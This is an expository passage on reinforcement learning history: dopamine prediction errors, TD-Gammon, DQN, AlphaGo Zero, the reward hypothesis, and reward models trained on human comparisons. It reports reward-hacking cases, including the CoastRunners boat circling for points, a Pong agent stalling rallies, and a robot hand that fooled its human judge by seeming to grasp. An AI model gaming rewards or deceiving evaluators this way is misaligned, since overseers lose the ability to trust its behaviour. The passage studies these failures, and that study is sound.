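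An unexpected drop of juice made many of the neurons fire a short burst. Once the monkey had learned that juice followed a cue, the burst came after the cue, and the juice produced little or no response. If the researchers then withheld the juice, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time it should have arrived.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared these recordings with the temporal-difference error. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the cue arrives without warning. Before learning, the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the cue has a value of 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the cue and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These errors follow the same pattern as the recordings, in which the burst moved from the juice to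 the cue and firing dipped when the juice failed to arrive.

On this account, dopamine carries the correction to a prediction rather than the reward itself, since a fully expected reward produces no burst. The critic's signal plays the same role in the pole balancer. Other circuits in the animal would have to determine how much a drop of juice is worth, and evolution presumably shaped those.

The match depended on assuming that the brain tracks how long ago the cue appeared, since otherwise the dip could not come at the right moment. The model represented this time by treating each moment after the cue as a separate state. The neurons also fire only a few times a second at rest, so their firing rate can rise much more for a pleasant surprise than it can fall for an unpleasant one. The recordings showed only correlations, which left open whether the bursts cause learning or merely accompany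 it.

### Turning the neurons on and off

Optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, let researchers test whether dopamine signals cause learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues used it in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013) to study an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a sound predicts sugar water. The experimenter then presents the sound and a light together, followed by the same sugar water. The rat normally learns little about the light, because the sound already predicts the reward and leaves no error to learn from. Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial error by triggering the dopamine neurons when the sugar water arrived. When later tested with the light alone, these rats looked for the reward more than the control animals did.

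In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested the step in which A's value rises because of B. They taught rats that one cue predicted food, then presented a new cue followed by the old one, without food. Rats normally come to respond to the new cue as well, but they did not when the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons at the start of the old cue. The same suppression left blocking intact, so the old cue still predicted food. The dopamine burst at the old cue seems to have acted as an error that teaches about earlier events, as the theory requires.

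Some causal results fit the temporal-difference account less well. *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* (Sharpe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) found that dopamine could also help rats learn that one neutral cue follows another, before either had any link with reward. A plain temporal-difference error concerns only value, so it can't account for this learning. Dopamine may therefore support kinds of learning that the critic's signal doesn't, even if it also serves as that signal.

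### Many predictions instead of one

Dopamine neurons don't all react alike. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation drawn from machine learning programs that predict the whole range of possible returns, not just the average. Suppose a reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a predictor corrects its prediction V by a fraction of each error, α⁺ after good surprises and α⁻ after bad ones. If the fractions are equal, V settles around 0.5. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, V settles around 0.75, where α⁺(1 − V) equals α⁻V. With the opposite bias, it settles around 0.25. A population of predictors with different biases therefore holds information about the spread of the rewards.

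The researchers looked for this in recordings from mice that had received drops of seven different sizes. Each neuron had a reversal point, a drop size below which it fired less than usual and above which it fired more. The reversal points differed consistently between neurons, whereas they should have agreed apart from noise if all the neurons shared one prediction. Neurons with higher reversal points also reacted more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory predicts. The researchers could reconstruct the approximate spread of drop sizes from the neurons' responses.

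In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found a similar variety in discounting. Some dopamine neurons in mice responded almost as strongly to cues for distant rewards as to cues for near ones, while the response of others fell off quickly as the delay grew. The designer of a program usually has to pick one discount factor, γ, in advance. A brain with many discount factors could keep track of when a reward is due as well as how much it is worth.

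### Looking back from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) rejected the prediction-error account and proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it. If a cue appears 100 times and food follows ten times, but food never comes without the cue, then the cue predicts food only 10% of the time, even though it precedes all of the food. An animal that looks backwards can find the likely cause from those ten meals and work out the forward prediction afterwards. In this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

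The researchers measured dopamine release in mice in a series of tests designed to distinguish the two theories. In one, the mice received drops of sugar water at random times with no cue. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response to each drop should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew with repeated drops, as the rival model predicted. The older theory could explain this growth if the mice were still learning to recognise the sugar water and how rewarding it was, but the basic model doesn't include that learning.

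Other results from the same year favoured temporal-difference models. In *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses mirrors the progression of temporal difference error in machine learning*, Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022) found that the dopamine response in mice moved gradually back from the reward towards the cue during learning. Temporal-difference models without long eligibility traces predict this shift, but earlier experiments had rarely detected it.

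*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) tested the two theories against each other. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, and then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to the odour. When a different odour preceded the extra rewards, neither response changed. The retrospective model of Jeong and colleagues failed to predict this difference. A temporal-difference model could explain the difference if it suitably represented the time between trials. Rewards that come without warning raise the value of waiting, so the odour raises the animal's expectation of reward by less.

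The older theory is most open to criticism on that condition about the time between trials. Nobody can directly observe which states an animal's brain distinguishes, and a modeller who can choose them after seeing the data can fit many results. Qian and colleagues partly answered this criticism by training neural networks on the task with temporal-difference errors. The networks developed representations similar to those the researchers had designed by hand.

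*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Jeong's group, found that mice learned proportionally more from each reward when the gap between rewards was longer. If rewards came ten times as far apart, the mice needed only about a tenth as many, so the total time to learn hardly changed. A temporal-difference model with a fixed step size would predict roughly the same progress per reward regardless of the gap. Its supporters could make the step size α depend on the interval, but the retrospective model already implies the relationship. Each side can point to a recent experiment that the other's standard model doesn't explain, and the dispute remains open.

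Dopamine may do different jobs in different parts of the brain. Greenstreet, Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice learning to respond to sounds. In the tail of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, dopamine tracked how unexpected an action was in the situation, regardless of its value. Such a signal would strengthen whatever the animal does often and so help to form habits, much like the reinforcement by repetition that Klopf had tried to exclude from his model neuron.

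## Backgammon, Go and a boat race: the score as reward

A few years before neuroscientists compared temporal-difference errors with dopamine, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used those errors to train a backgammon program, TD-Gammon. Its only reward was the result of the game, with no fixed count of pieces like Samuel's. The program came to play nearly as well as the best human players.

### TD-Gammon

Backgammon players roll dice and race their checkers round the board in opposite directions. Landing on a lone opposing checker sends it back to the far end. The first player to take all their own checkers off the board wins one point, or two if the loser has taken none off (a gammon).

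*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the neural network at the program's core. In its simplest form, the network receives the number of White and Black checkers at each location. It returns four numbers, which estimate each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon. The program plays both sides, choosing each move by evaluating the position after every legal move and picking the best one for the side whose turn it is. The agent is the network together with this rule, and its environment is the board, the dice and an opponent that uses the same network.

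After each move, the program changes the network's weights w by

Δw = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is one of the four estimates at step t, α is a small step size, and ∇Yₖ measures how much each weight affects the estimate for an earlier position k. The factor λ works as an eligibility trace. Suppose White's estimated chance of an ordinary win drops from 0.55 to 0.48 after a move. The error is −0.07, so the program lowers its estimate for the position before the move. If λ is 0.7, it also corrects the estimate for the position one step earlier, scaled by 0.7, and for the one before that, scaled by 0.49. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next prediction. If White wins from a position the network had rated at 0.9, the error is 0.1.

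Tesauro based the reward on the rules of backgammon but left out the rare triple win. He also trained the program without the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes. After training, the program used a formula from the 1970s to make doubling decisions.

At first the weights were random, so both sides moved at random and a game could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network learned to hit enemy checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 internal units matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

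Tesauro then gave TD-Gammon the hand-made features he had designed for Neurogammon, such as measures of how strong a blockade was. The versions that played champions therefore contained some human knowledge, and from version 2.0 the program also searched a little way ahead.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
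| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Forty games are too few to separate skill from the luck of the dice, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Kit Woolsey, one of the top-ranked players, analysed dozens of the program's games and thought its judgement of complicated positions was far better than his own, though he could still outplay it on technical points. The program also changed how people play. For about 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. Some leading players tried it with success, and slotting virtually disappeared from tournaments.

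TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is enough to hide the difference between a master's move and an ordinary one. Tesauro argued that it could still choose well because the positions a player chooses between are very similar, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount. If two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.25 points and the network rates them at 0.42 and 0.37, it still picks the better one.

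### A million games against a thousand years

Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. Dynamic programming could in principle find the best strategy by sweeping through all of them repeatedly, but Barto and his colleagues estimated that a single sweep would take the fastest computers of the day over 1,000 years. TD-Gammon needed more than a million games. At 55 moves each, a million games contain 55 million positions, or about one in two trillion of the total.

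Such a small sample is enough because self-play concentrates the computation on positions that actually occur in games, which most of the 10²⁰ almost never do, and because the network applies what it learns from one position to similar ones, as Samuel's polynomial did. Barto concluded from this that reinforcement learning, though slower than supervised learning, was extremely fast compared with dynamic programming. The comparison slightly favors TD-Gammon, since the program only approximates the strategy that dynamic programming would find exactly.

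Backgammon also suited the method unusually well. The dice force the program into varied positions, so it explores without needing a separate mechanism for doing so. They also help bring every game to an end, even between random players, and without an ending there would be no reward to learn from. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, a program that plays itself may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that still works when it is its own opponent. He expected such games to need randomness from some other source.

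### Atari games from pixels

For the next two decades, people applying reinforcement learning usually had to decide how to describe the state to the learner. DeepMind, a London company, removed much of that work with the deep Q-network, or DQN, which it tested on seven Atari video games in 2013 and on 49 in 2015. DQN combines Q-learning with a convolutional network, a type of network suited to images. The network takes the last four screen frames as input and outputs an estimated return for each joystick action.

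This is the combination that Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad, so the estimates could easily have grown without limit. DeepMind used two devices to prevent this, and Bista treats both as ways to stabilise training:

- Experience replay stores up to a million recent steps and trains the network on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too alike to be good training data.
- A target network, which is an older copy of the weights, supplies the term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) in the update. The program refreshes the copy only every 10,000 updates, so the target doesn't shift each time the network learns something.

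The reward was the change in the game's score, but DeepMind cut every gain to +1 and every loss to −1 so that the same settings worked in every game. A target worth 100 points therefore gave the agent the same reward as one worth 10. In 2015 the agent reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of the 49 games. It learned almost nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring.

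### AlphaGo Zero

Go has no dice, and a position can have hundreds of legal moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, began by learning from games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had only the rules and started from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

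For each position, one network outputs a probability p for every move and a value v, which predicts the winner. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest total of average value so far plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a high probability and smaller for moves the search has already tried often, much like the upper-confidence rules for bandits. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

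The search concentrates on the moves that hold up best, so the share of simulations that each move receives is usually a better guide than p alone. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.10, but the search spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The program records 0.50 as the training target for that move. When the game ends, it also records the result z for every position, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training then minimises

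(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a)

where π(a) is the search's share for move a. The first term pulls the value towards the result of the game, and the second pulls the probabilities towards the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn provides better targets. The cycle resembles Howard's policy iteration, with the search improving the policy and the results evaluating it. Barto sees Samuel's much simpler lookahead as a precursor of this kind of search.

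The arrangement also avoids a weakness of MENACE, which gave credit to blunders whenever it won. In AlphaGo Zero, the target for a move comes from the search, so a lucky win doesn't by itself make a blunder more likely. The win still trains the value output to predict a win from that position, but such errors largely average out over millions of games. Tesauro's guess about randomness also proved right. AlphaGo Zero added noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, and in training it chose the first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to how often the search had tried each one.

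After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

### Why games suit the method

In backgammon and Go, the rules define success. The designers don't have to weigh winning against other goals, and a program can check who won without error. The reward can therefore come at the end of the game and still measure exactly what the designers want.

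Games are also quick to simulate. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second during its three days of training, and a person who played ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play as many. Tesauro pointed out that a program learning to trade in financial markets has only a fixed amount of historical data to train on. A game program also doesn't have to deal with the physics of motors and joints, as a robot does, because it only selects the next position from a list of legal ones.

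A third advantage is that failure harms nobody. A learner has to make mistakes to find out how bad they are, and TD-Gammon could lose a million games without consequences. Barto calls such environments benign because the worst outcome is tolerable. He repeats Wiener's warning about machines that carry out a purpose literally and thinks it matters less in simulation, but it matters again as soon as someone uses the learned policy in the real world.

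Most tasks outside games lack at least one of these advantages. Even some games lack the first, because their scores don't always measure success.

### The boat that went in circles

In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described such a case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. They had trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

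The agent found a lagoon away from the main route where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Without needing to finish the course, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. OpenAI did not publish the absolute scores, but according to its post, a boat completing the course normally could not score as high.

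Suppose, for illustration, that the course has 50 targets worth one point each and takes 100 seconds to complete, while a boat circling in the lagoon earns three points every five seconds. In 100 seconds, circling earns 60 points and racing earns 50. An agent that maximises points should therefore circle, and better training would only make it circle more efficiently.

The game's makers decided what earned points, and the researchers chose to use those points as the reward. The makers' choice had probably caused little trouble before, because people who play a racing game generally want to win regardless of points. The agent had no motive to win apart from the points. Its behaviour is an early example of reward hacking, which later appeared in language models.

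DeepMind (2020) explained the boat as a case of reward shaping gone wrong. Shaping means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal, to make learning easier. Andrew Ng and colleagues had shown in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward for moving from s to s′. If there is no discount (γ = 1) and Φ is the boat's distance along the course in metres, moving forward 10 metres adds 10 and drifting back 10 metres subtracts 10. The extra rewards over any full circle then sum to zero, whereas the targets in the lagoon rewarded the boat again on every lap.

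DeepMind's account doesn't quite fit the original description, in which the score was the whole reward and there was no separate reward for finishing. Well-designed shaping would have had to start from a reward for finishing. But that reward alone might have taught the agent nothing if it never completed the course by accident. DQN had this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is why it is so tempting to use a score with frequent points as the reward. A reward has to both define the task and help the agent learn it, and a reward that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

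OpenAI suggested that the agent could learn from human demonstrations or from people's evaluations of its behaviour, or could infer from many similar games that racers try to finish. Clark and Amodei thought that very little human feedback might have stopped the circling. They also warned that a learned reward could be wrong or give high values to behaviour that serves no sensible goal.

### Can one number express any goal?

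The boat's reward was wrong, but a correct one is easy to describe, for example 1 for finishing first and 0 for everything else. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, is that a suitable reward exists for "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The boat race isn't a counterexample, because the hypothesis doesn't imply that anyone will find the suitable reward.

The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if both this claim and the reward hypothesis are true, reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence.

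Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that acts to avoid hunger, for instance, has to recognise nuts, plan where to bury them and remember where they are. On this view, a sufficiently capable agent in a rich environment would develop such abilities without a separate objective for each. The example makes it plausible that these abilities help to earn reward, but it doesn't show that a learner could acquire them from reward alone in a reasonable time, since a squirrel starts life with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

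### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the more modest claim that reward can express any task. They imagined a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to do something. Alice may specify a set of acceptable policies, rank the policies, or rank the possible sequences of states and actions. She then looks for a Markov reward that expresses the task, one that depends only on Bob's present step, not his history. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes cases that no such reward can express.

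Suppose, for example, that Bob alternates between a left room and a right room, and in each he can press button 1 or button 2. Alice wants him to press different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't mind which button goes with which room. Let the rewards for buttons 1 and 2 be a₁ and a₂ in the left room and b₁ and b₂ in the right. Without a discount, the policies Alice accepts earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁ per round, and those she rejects earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Both pairs add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the other two. A discount only multiplies the b's by a constant, so the argument still holds. The same difficulty arises if Alice wants Bob to always walk in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

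Alice can solve this problem by changing the description of the state. If the state in the right room includes which button Bob pressed in the left room, she can reward him for pressing the other button.

Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists and report when none does, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithms calculate how often each policy visits each state. This turns each requirement that one policy earn more than another into a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard methods can solve a set of these inequalities. But Alice has to know the environment to use the algorithms, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have none that works in all of them. For example, awarding points for hitting targets might work on a course where the targets stay down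 but fail on one where they come back.

Tasks that no reward can express also arise outside contrived cases. The researchers drew sets of acceptable policies at random in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly all their settings some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### Five conditions

Bowling and colleagues asked what must be true of a goal for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries that yield one history or another. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

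- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into A and B, with the same probability, doesn't change which is preferable.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions guarantee a utility u for every history, so the reward for a step could be the change in utility. But that change may depend on the whole history so far, so computing it could require a perfect memory. A fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, makes the reward depend only on the present step. It requires that adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t.

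A Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold, and the utility then satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history h with the step t in front of it. This is the recursion behind the Bellman equation, with a discount that may vary from step to step. Alice's task fails the fifth condition. If Bob has pressed button 1 on the left, button 2 is better on the right, and if he has pressed button 2, button 1 is better. The first step would have to reverse the sign of the difference, and a factor between 0 and 1 can't do that.

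The paper settles the hypothesis in one sense, but no theorem can decide whether the goals that people care about meet the conditions.

### Objections to a single number

Many tasks involve several aims. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A designer can give each aim a weight and add them up, as the designer of the can-collecting robot did, but some goals set a limit instead of a price. Suppose the taxi should earn as much as possible while its average safety score stays at or above zero:

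| Plan | Earnings | Safety | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 10 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |

A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. But once C makes up half of each plan, the plan with B is better, which violates independence. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that this is a flaw in the goal, since it lets the taxi offset dangerous trips with very safe ones. That reply has some merit against limits on averages, but engineers use such limits all the time, and a theory of "all of what we mean by goals" ought to cover them.

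Aversion to risk causes a different difficulty. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it should choose 0 after a 1 and 1 after a 0, so that the total is always 1. The right choice depends on a past reward, so a Markov reward can express the goal only if the state includes that past reward, which makes this only a problem of description, like Alice's.

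Completeness is harder to repair. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) grants that the reward hypothesis has served the field well, but argues that a reward can't encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Two values are incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equal, as some philosophers say of justice and mercy. They are incommensurable when no common unit measures both. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either ranked or tied. Adding information to the state doesn't help here, because the designer may have no judgement about how the two outcomes compare.

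Psychologists have also found that people's choices regularly break the rules of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person may have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This defence is reasonable in Go, where the rules state the goal, but weaker when a designer has to infer the goal from people's choices, because the inconsistencies are then part of the evidence.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that reinforcement learning developed around problems, such as those in games and control engineering, where success is clearly defined and the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. Human preferences, however, change over time and differ between people, so reducing them to one reward function means deciding whose preferences count and by how much.

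## The simulated backflip: reward learned from comparisons

In June 2017, six months after OpenAI described the boat that went in circles, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind reported that they had taught a simulated robot called Hopper, little more than a jointed leg, to do backflips. Its reward was based on the choices of a person who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) designed the method, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or express it as a formula.

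According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip. It multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depended on the robot's height and some of its other movements. The formula worked, but the flips were much less elegant than those learned from comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. For other tasks, such as scrambling an egg, it is hard to see what the formula would be.

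The agent still needs a number for each step, and a choice between two clips doesn't supply one. Psychologists and statisticians had been studying how to turn such choices into numbers since the 1920s.

### A scale for the seriousness of crimes

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone gave 266 students a list of all 171 pairs of 19 crimes, from vagrancy to homicide. The students underlined the more serious crime in each pair. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone reasoned that the size of the majority shows how far apart two crimes are in seriousness. If 90% of judges think crime A is worse than crime B, and 55% think B is worse than crime C, then the gap between A and B must be much larger than the gap between B and C.

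To calculate the gaps, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumed that a person's impression of the same item varies from one occasion to the next. He defined the scale so that these variations follow a normal distribution. The distance between two items is then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much impressions of each item vary, and r is the correlation between impressions of the two items. The share of judgements in favour of item 1 determines x₁₂, which is 0 for an even split, 0.13 for 55% and 1.28 for 90%. In the simplest version all the σ's are equal and r is zero, so the distance is proportional to x₁₂. A and B are then about ten times as far apart as B and C.

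Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct", but he could check whether it fitted the data. For one pair of crimes, it predicted that 83% of the students would call the first more serious, and 82% did. Occasionally a prediction was off by 8 or 9 percentage points. The scale also placed rape above homicide, although 56% of the students called homicide more serious when they compared the two directly. Rape came out higher because the scale also took into account how the students compared each of the two with the other 17 crimes. Thurstone thought that unreliable data might explain the reversal.

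### From choices to a training loss

The American statistician Ralph Bradley came to the problem through taste tests, in which people judge more easily if they have only a few samples to compare at a time. In 1952 he and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula than Thurstone's. Each item has a positive worth w, and people choose item 1 over item 2 with probability w₁/(w₁ + w₂). Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with the same formula in 1929, for rating chess players, and reports that it gives results very similar to Thurstone's. If each item's score r is the natural logarithm of its worth, the formula becomes

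P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Christiano and colleagues used this formula to train a reward model, a neural network that gives a reward to each step of the agent's behaviour. The score of a clip is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Training changes the network to reduce the loss

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 beats 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 beats 1)]

where the sum covers all the comparisons so far. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person called it a tie, both are ½.

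Suppose the network gives the first clip a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. The formula then gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person prefers the first clip, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they prefer the second. A choice of the first clip pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27, and a choice of the second pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. If many people judged this pair and 73% of them chose the first clip, the two pushes would balance and the gap would stay at 1.

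Only the gap between the scores matters, so 102 and 101 would give the same result. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't determine whether every reward should be higher by some constant, and that constant matters in tasks that end. The researchers had removed the endings from their tasks, but for a different reason. If an episode stops when the robot falls over, the agent can learn from the ending that falling is bad.

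A judge who is always consistent causes a different problem. If people always prefer the first clip, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so nothing limits the gap. If someone then chooses the other clip when the gap is 10, the loss is 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces that loss to about 3. They also penalised large weights in the network.

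### The training loop

The researchers ran the following steps in parallel:

1. The agent acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to increase the total reward from the reward model.
2. A program cuts the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and selects pairs to show to a person.
3. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell".
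4. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the agent continues learning from the updated rewards.

The reward model was an average of several networks, usually three, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The program showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, since a person's answer should be most informative there. This rule was crude, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

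The agent is the policy. Its environment includes the simulator and the reward model, and its reward is the reward model's output. The people who compare the clips set that reward only indirectly, and they usually follow instructions from the researchers.

For the backflip, one person made about 900 comparisons while the agent accumulated some 70 hours of simulated experience. Each comparison used two 1.5-second clips, so the person watched about 45 minutes, or roughly 1% of the total. Without a reward model, someone would have had to score all 70 hours. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

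### Robots and Atari games

To measure how well the method worked, the researchers first used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the agent. In the Atari games, they blacked out the part of the screen that showed the score. They compared agents trained on human judgements with agents trained on the real reward and agents trained on artificial judgements that always favoured the clip with the higher real reward.

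On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Human judgements ranged from half as efficient as the artificial ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did better. The instructions for Ant told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. Agents trained on 1,400 artificial judgements did slightly better on average than those trained on the real reward. The researchers suggested that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, much as the critic did for the pole balancer.

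Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game. On most games the agent learned a good deal, but often less than it would have from the score. It did better than the researchers' standard method on *Enduro*, a driving game in which an agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car. The judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn before it first overtook a car.

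The method could also train behaviour for which the task had no reward. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. After about 1,300 comparisons, an agent in *Enduro* learned to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

The evidence has some limits. Each result with human judgements came from a single run, while the others were averages of three or five. The researchers themselves judged the clips for two of the robot tasks and for all the new behaviours. On the remaining tasks, contractors chose the clip "in which better things happen", but the researchers had told them which things were better. For Hopper's ordinary task, for instance, they were told to favour movement to the right and use height to break ties. The experiment showed that people can convey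 a goal through comparisons, but because the contractors were applying the researchers' criteria, it did not test whether a reward model can capture what a varied group of people want.

### Pong, Q*bert and the robot hand

In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On *Pong*, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described this as reward hacking in *Learning through human feedback*. As the agent's behaviour changed, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model could predict too much reward there. New comparisons during training can correct such errors because they show people what the agent is currently doing.

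In *Q\*bert*, in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that clips of one or two seconds were too confusing to judge. Longer clips give more context but take longer to watch.

The failure with the robot hand had another cause. The agent was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The person comparing the clips mistook this for grasping, so the reward model could have predicted the person's choices perfectly and still rewarded the wrong behaviour. More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, because people would have made the same mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier to judge depth.

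### Demonstrations and direct scores

Researchers had tried other ways to get rewards from people. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that an agent was already behaving optimally and asked which rewards would explain its behaviour. But many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose an agent with a discount of 0.9 moves from A to B in the two-state world, and the move itself earns nothing. An observer learns only that 0.9 times the reward in B is at least as large as the reward for stopping in A. Rewards of 0.5 for A and 1 for B fit this, and so do 0.5 and 100. Rewards of zero everywhere fit any behaviour.

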